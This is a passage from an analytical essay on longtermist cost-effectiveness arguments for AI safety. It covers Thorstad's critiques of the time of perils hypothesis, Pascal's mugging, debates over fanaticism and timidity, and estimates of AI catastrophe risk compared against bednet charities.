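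### Why would the risk fall?

Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given people the means to destroy themselves. Later technology will presumably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. To get the largest values in the table, a pessimist needs a reason to expect risk to fall from 20% to 0.01%, a factor of 2,000, within a few centuries.

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who described the time of perils, thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad answers that neither explains how this would reduce risk so far or so fast. A country with 5% of the world's people already has reason to protect them, so merging it into a world state would multiply the number of people its government cares about by only twenty. That calculation omits the benefit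 of having no rivals to race against in building dangerous weapons, but nobody has shown that ending such races would make the world 2,000 times safer.

Economic growth offers a more precise mechanism. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, some workers produce consumer goods, which raises existential risk, and others produce safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so a society that allocates its labor optimally moves workers into safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk rises at first, then falls exponentially toward zero. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* gives the intuition that richer and smarter people will spend more and more on not dying.

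Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption is the main danger. Pessimists worry chiefly about AI and engineered pathogens, which come from advances in technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer them toward it. Countries tend to underspend on protection when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future generations. Another problem is that the risk in Aschenbrenner's model may keep rising for several centuries. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries instead of two, the value of a 10% cut in risk falls from 160v to 3v, even if the later risk is only 0.01%.

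Others expect settling space to make humanity safe. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20% risk per century, the chance of losing them all in the same century would be about one in ten million. Risks from asteroids and volcanoes are plausibly independent, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI or an engineered pathogen could travel between planets. The astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that settlements light-years apart might have years of warning, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia to build. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 1% chance of lasting two thousand years.

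Advanced AI might also end the perils, for example if a single AI system came to govern civilization and managed every other risk. *High risk, low reward* mentions this possibility in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. That is a large omission when the argument concerns AI safety, because many people who fear AI most also expect a well-designed AI to bring lasting safety. If they are right, the perilous period could end this century, and work on AI safety would help decide whether it ends well. But they would still have to show that such a system could keep risk near zero for thousands of centuries.

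### Three mistakes

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. The first mistake it identifies is confusing cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many centuries, with per-century risk. Bostrom valued a 10^-8 reduction in existential risk at 10^8 lives by assuming that it adds a 10^-8 chance of living out a billion years on Earth. A billion years is ten million centuries, so if the risk is constant, even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long requires (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8, which makes r about 1.8 in a million per century (the working paper prints 1.6). If risk starts at 20% per century, people would have to cut it by a factor of about a hundred thousand, and all later generations would have to keep it that low. The objection is much weaker if risk is going to fall anyway, because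 most of a small gain in this century's chance of survival then carries over to the chance of surviving into the distant future.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the dangers that a project leaves in place. Greaves and MacAskill's Earthbound scenario has 10^14 future lives, but a constant risk of 20% per century reduces the expected number to 4 × 10^10. Accounting for background risk also weakens the case for biosecurity. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used three models to estimate the extinction risk from biological threats, and their highest estimate was 2% per century. Using that estimate, the $250 billion program in Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example would save a year of life for 12.5 cents. Thorstad calculates that the cost would be $250 if total existential risk is 20% per century and the program lowers biological risk only in the present century.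 The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

For the biological Milky Way scenario, he gets 4 × 10^25 lives at 20% risk per century, still more than Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24. But he assumes, as a concession to his opponents, that people fill the galaxy from the next century on. Ships traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 10,000 years to reach stars 1,000 light-years away, and at 20% risk per century, the chance of humanity surviving that long is about 2 in 10 billion.

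The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and most rich countries are already below 2. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the global rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Some people expect groups with high fertility to make up a growing share of the population, or technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that the population will stay near carrying capacity, but much weaker grounds for confidence about birth rates a thousand years from now. Digital populations might also grow differently, and Thorstad notes that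 people could design them to expand.

Thorstad makes a similar point about a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which people start settling the stars in a thousand years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on global health, and finds that preventing extinction does more good if the long-run risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends settlers to a star five light-years away. This lowers the threshold to about 0.145% per century. Both thresholds depend on Tarsney's deliberately low estimate that $1 million raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14. Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate is 10^-8 per $1 million, half a million times higher.

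### The AI example with continuing risk

Thorstad's formulas can be applied to Greaves and MacAskill's AI example. (The results below are new arithmetic and appear in neither of their papers.) In that example $1 billion lowers existential risk by 10^-5, so $100 lowers it by 10^-12. Multiplying 10^-12 by the number of lives to expect if humanity survives this century gives the lives saved per $100. With ten billion lives per century, that number depends only on the risk:

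| Existential risk per century | Expected lives if we survive this century | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 5 × 10^10 | 0.05 |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.01% | 5 × 10^10 | 0.05 |
| 1% forever | 10^12 | 1 |
| 0.1% forever | 10^13 | 10 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 8 × 10^12 | 8 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 8 × 10^13 | 80 |
| 20% this century, then 0.01% | 10^14 | 100 |

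The last row matches Greaves and MacAskill's smallest figure, their restricted estimate of 10^14 lives. To accept it, a pessimist has to believe that the danger will almost vanish within a hundred years. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 lives also requires a far larger population than Earth can hold. The two sides can agree on how much $1 billion lowers this century's risk and still differ by a factor of 20 trillion on the value of that reduction, because they disagree about how many lives to expect if we survive.

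Even in the first row, AI safety spending saves twice as many lives per dollar as bednets. That advantage isn't astronomical and could easily reverse, because it depends on Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. But the first row also combines a total risk of 20% with an AI risk of only 0.1%, and few pessimists believe both. If AI accounts for half of the 20%, and $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, the absolute reduction is 10^-3 and $100 saves five lives, 200 times as many as bednets. So if AI risk is high, AI safety looks like a good use of money, but its value still isn't astronomical. On the demographers' projection of 20 to 30 billion future births, the original 10^-5 reduction saves 0.02 to 0.03 lives per $100, about the same as bednets.

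Both of Thorstad's papers treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, which fits asteroid impacts better than catastrophes caused by AI. A regime run by an AI might face much less risk than a human civilization, and so last much longer. If a vast population lived badly under it, the harm could be astronomical even if humanity would otherwise have died out soon.

### How likely is a long, safe future?

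The usual reply to Thorstad is that nobody can be sure that risk will stay high. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Suppose someone is 99% sure that risk will remain at 20% forever and gives the other 1% to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. In the AI example, $100 then saves an expected 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 80, or about 0.85 lives, nearly all of them from the unlikely scenario. The weakness of the arguments for a time of perils therefore doesn't justify ignoring the hypothesis.

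The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) uses much larger numbers in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Even if Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the blogger argues, lowering existential risk by 10^-20 saves 10^28 lives in expectation. On these numbers, dividing the value by a hundred to allow for Thorstad's objections makes no practical difference.

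Thorstad answers that his critics give a probability without evidence for it. The versions of the time of perils that produce enormous values combine four claims: that risk is now 10–20% per century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10^-15. Anyone can invent scenarios with huge stakes, such as a future in which everyone is forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, but most of them must have tiny probabilities because at most one of any set of competing scenarios can be true.

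In a comment under the post, Yetter-Chappell replies that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are initially implausible, and that Thorstad cannot assume his own starting point is neutral. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions implausible, including what he takes to be near-certainty that nobody will settle other star systems within two thousand years. He also thinks the researcher Carl Shulman has made a reasonable case that civilization would become stable if it survived the next few centuries.

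Thorstad is right that assigning a low probability to a claim with so many parts needs no special defense. But the parts are not independent, since whatever made civilization safe enough to survive one million years would probably help it survive the next million. The case for reducing risk also doesn't depend on the first claim, because if risk is already low and stays low, the simple model gives a long future without any time of perils.

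In the AI example, an Earthbound future of 10^14 lives would be enough on its own to match bednets if it had a 1 in 4,000 chance of following from our survival. A future of 10^24 lives would need a chance of only about 1 in 40 trillion. Thorstad's arguments give good reasons to doubt that surviving this century would lead to a future that large, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify a probability below 1 in 40 trillion, or why a probability that small should decide how to spend $1 billion.

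## Should a tiny chance of a vast payoff decide what we do?

Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). In expectation the gamble saves a million lives, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But the gamble will almost certainly save nobody, and the thousand people will die. They grant that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and they count this problem among the most serious threats to their case for strong longtermism.

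Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept it, because a large enough payoff can outweigh any low probability. The total view sets no limit, since each additional good life adds as much as the one before. Beckstead conceded in his thesis that his argument also leads to fanaticism. On his assumptions, another good century always makes history better, however many good centuries came before.

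### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger again. Formal versions of Occam's razor assign lower probabilities to hypotheses that take longer computer programs to describe. But a very short program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky had no solution to this problem. He expected a person to laugh off the threat, but worried that an AI might do the calculation and hand over the money.

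Some readers replied that paying the mugger might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that with stakes this high, even a slight difference in probability is enough to favor paying.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay its contents many times over. Pascal resists at first, because the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy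 days, which is more than the wallet is worth to him, so Pascal hands it over.

The mugger gets Pascal to name a probability before telling him the size of the prize. If Pascal instead lowered his credence in proportion to the size of the promise, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more, but Yudkowsky's point about short programs makes such a steep drop hard to justify. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel by Russell (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility, and the two discuss how far this would protect him next time.

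The mugger offers no evidence except his word, whereas the case for AI risk rests on arguments about how capable systems would behave and on the judgment of people who build them. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is a hundred billion times higher than the chance Pascal gives that the mugger is telling the truth. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* likens work on existential risk to voting, and notes that people sometimes misapply the term to cases with high stakes, regardless of the probability.

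However, 1 in 100,000 is only the chance of averting the catastrophe, and the astronomical payoff also requires a vast future to follow. If someone reaches the main estimate of 10^24 lives by giving a settled Milky Way a one-in-a-trillion chance, then the chance that $1 billion secures that future is 10^-5 × 10^-12, or 10^-17, a tenth of Pascal's credence in the mugger. For someone who gives the same future a 1% chance, it is 10^-7. So whether a person who accepts the figure of 10^24 is in Pascal's position depends on how likely they think the galactic future is.

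Balfour (2021) uses this weakness in a new dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He claims no magic powers, and relies instead on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every rule that excludes fanaticism has serious drawbacks. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%.

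| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but anyone who accepts all of them gives up a certain year for almost certain death that night. There are three ways to respond:

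- Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- Refuse some trade. At that point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
- Deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

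The exact numbers in the story don't matter, because if the devil lowered the chance by only a millionth of a percent each time, he would just need more trades. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set the third option aside, although they think their results fairly count in its favor.

Timidity seems less sensible in particular cases. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers a new mechanism that saves 10,000, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999, which is plainly better. The next model saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such improvements, the mechanism saves 10^1003 people, or nobody if it malfunctions. Each step was an improvement, yet a timid person may have to say that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003.

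### Ignoring small chances or limiting value

One way to be timid is to ignore very improbable outcomes. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this idea, which goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. In the simplest version, what a person ignores depends on how finely they describe the possible outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into millions of slightly different ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability, and someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole ten years.

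Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme good and bad results of a gamble, except to break ties. The probability cutoff then leads to strange choices, such as treating a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives as no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life.

Smith argues that decision-makers with limited time cannot calculate probabilities precisely, so any rule for them must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) replies that the same tolerance must apply to any cutoff for ignoring small chances. If people may ignore chances below one in a million, they may also ignore chances slightly above that, and so on until they may ignore everything.

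A cutoff's effect on the AI example also depends on which probability a person applies it to. The chance of an AI catastrophe in that example is 0.1%, so someone who ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 100,000 will still count both catastrophe and survival, and will value $1 billion that makes catastrophe less likely. They will ignore only the futures they consider very improbable, such as a galaxy full of people. If they still count a future of 10^14 lives on Earth, $100 for AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. The cutoff blocks the argument only for people who apply it to how much their own money changes the probability of catastrophe. They would treat $900 million for AI safety as worthless and $1.1 billion as very valuable.

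The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (outlined in a forum *Summary*) that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. The arithmetic above supports this view for anyone who thinks a long future is reasonably likely, but not for someone who accepts Thorstad's doubts about long-term survival and reaches an astronomical total only by counting remote possibilities.

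The other common timid view is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point additional lives or years add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of helping people here would then depend on events elsewhere. If enough wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world would already be close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would have only trivial value. A limit also doesn't eliminate long shots. Historians in a near-perfect society might be almost certain that the past was as good as the present. It could still be better to help a few people on the slim chance that the records are false and the past was terrible. The help would matter much only in that case, because otherwise the world would be too close to the limit.

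### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism even in an extreme case. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is to save the life, but he thinks people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is good evidence that people neglect chances they should care about, but it is little evidence that their intuitions are wrong when the chance is as small as 1 in 10^100.

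His main arguments concern what someone who rejects fanaticism must accept instead. One starts from uncertainty about the past. Suppose you are so uncertain how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley that saving one more life barely changes the probability that the world's total value exceeds any given level. A gamble with a tiny chance of a vast payoff may then raise that probability by more, whichever level you pick. An option that gives a higher probability of exceeding each level is surely better, so you should take the gamble.

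But you could spend years studying the Indus Valley until you knew exactly how well things went there. If you reject fanaticism, whatever you discovered, you would conclude that the gamble was no better than saving the life. You would therefore have to prefer the gamble now while knowing that more information would certainly change your mind. Wilkinson considers this irrational and more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

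The argument requires unusually wide uncertainty about how much value the universe contains. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that people have such uncertainty, because nobody knows how many planets are inhabited. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is enough to favor many gambles with a chance of success as low as one in a billion, and probably much lower. If so, people would gain little in practice by rejecting fanaticism.

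Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by Wilkinson's argument or by Beckstead and Thomas's argument from distant events. He shows that the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. Narrower versions of the principles do support fanaticism, but he considers all the resulting consistent positions very strange.

Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. Imagine a gamble with a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than saving any finite number of people for certain. Yet every possible outcome saves only a finite number. Given two separate gambles of this kind, a fanatic would exchange the result of the first, whatever it was, for a try at the second, even though the two gambles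 are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory faces similar problems, including those that don't use expected value.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that fanatics will almost inevitably become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward beats any sure good, then the same chance of an infinite reward must beat it too. A civilization that was almost certain infinite value was impossible would still have to devote nearly all its resources to looking for it, instead of building a utopia. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this might make little practical difference today, because a flourishing civilization would be best placed to find infinite value if there is any. But the main reason to prevent climate change would then be that doing so slightly raises the chance of finding it.

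Someone who rejects fanaticism may still be unable to escape it. Some philosophers treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and weigh each moral theory by its probability. On that approach, anyone who gives a fanatical theory even the slightest chance of being true ends up with fanatical preferences.

In his thesis, Beckstead proposes a compromise in which we reason like fanatics where that seems plausible and timidly where it does not. He claims that this is the best available policy given how poorly people understand these problems, but not that it is correct. It is a reasonable way to act, but it cannot settle a dispute over AI safety, because people disagree about whether fanatical reasoning is plausible there.

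### One donor or a whole society?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the probabilities in AI safety may not be small enough for this problem to arise. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet we don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They estimate that society's chance of averting an AI catastrophe by spending $1 billion is ten times higher than that risk.

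The helmet comparison leaves out what else the money could do. A helmet costs the cyclist very little, but the same $1 billion spent on bednets, at $4,000 per life, would save about 250,000 people. A society that chose AI safety would give up those lives for something with a 99.999% chance of making no difference. This is more like the choice between a thousand lives and a quintillion than the helmet comparison makes it seem.

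A single donor has a much smaller chance of averting catastrophe. A gift of $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so its proportional share of the effect is a 1 in 10 billion chance. (Greaves and MacAskill write $10 billion, but their result fits $1 billion.) Their nearest everyday comparison is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about 1 in a billion. They conclude that the probabilities may be problematically small for individuals but not for society, though they are inclined to distrust the intuition about individuals.

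It would be odd if the right use of money depended on who held it. If 100,000 people each had $10,000 and each refused to fund AI safety because the chance was too small, they would together turn down a project that a government with the same $1 billion should accept. Monton, however, treats individuals differently because maximizing expected value works well over a long run of decisions, but a person lives only once and makes too few decisions to expect a very unlikely gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that the moral value of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and that across enough of them even fanatical choices will eventually succeed.

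That reply works for independent gambles, but the 100,000 donors are all betting on the same event, and together they still have only a 1 in 100,000 chance. To have an even chance of at least one success, society would need about 69,000 separate billion-dollar projects with those odds, costing $69 trillion. The comparison with voting has a similar limit, because voters together are certain to decide an election. Society's probability is the better one to use because it does not change with how people divide up the money, but on these inputs it is still very small.

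### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Greaves and MacAskill's inputs may be too low, since most published estimates of the risk are higher than the 0.1% they assume. They note that people who choose to work on existential risk are likely to be unusually worried about it, but they expect little of this bias in surveys of AI researchers generally.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. The more specific outcome cannot be more likely, so either the wording affected the answers or the two groups of respondents differed by chance.

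Other forecasters are less worried. In a 2022 tournament organized by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions that resolve within a year or two, gave 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. That skill may not carry over to a question about 2100. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so that July. This counts against their forecasts of AI progress, although faster progress need not raise the risk of extinction proportionally.

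### The case from people alive today

With risks of this size, AI safety may not need future generations at all. Suppose that $1 billion still prevents 1% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise occur, and that a catastrophe kills the eight billion people alive today. Multiplying the risk by 1% and by eight billion, then dividing by the ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, gives the following results. (This is new arithmetic and does not come from Greaves and MacAskill.)

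| Chance of AI catastrophe | Present lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | one third |
| 0.38% | 0.03 | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 0.24 | 10 times |
| 5% | 0.4 | 16 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 32 times |

AI safety spending becomes more cost-effective than bednets once the risk of AI catastrophe reaches about 0.3%, just below the superforecasters' estimate. If the risk is 10%, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which few people would call a Pascalian gamble. The argument doesn't depend on digital minds, space settlement or an end to the time of perils. It is close to the cost-benefit case that Shulman and Thornley make to governments.

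The case for AI safety based on eight billion lives still depends on Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. If we counted an astronomical number of future lives, AI safety could still beat bednets even if that guess were enormously too high. But with only eight billion lives at stake, it would fall behind bednets if $1 billion prevented fewer than about 0.03% of catastrophes, even with a 10% risk. The table also assumes that every catastrophe kills everyone, whereas some would leave people alive under a bad regime.

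Counting only present people can also change which AI policies look best, because people alive today benefit from a great future only if they live to see it. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If safe advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a very generous assumption, then a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save more present lives than it lost. By Bostrom's astronomical estimate, a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.
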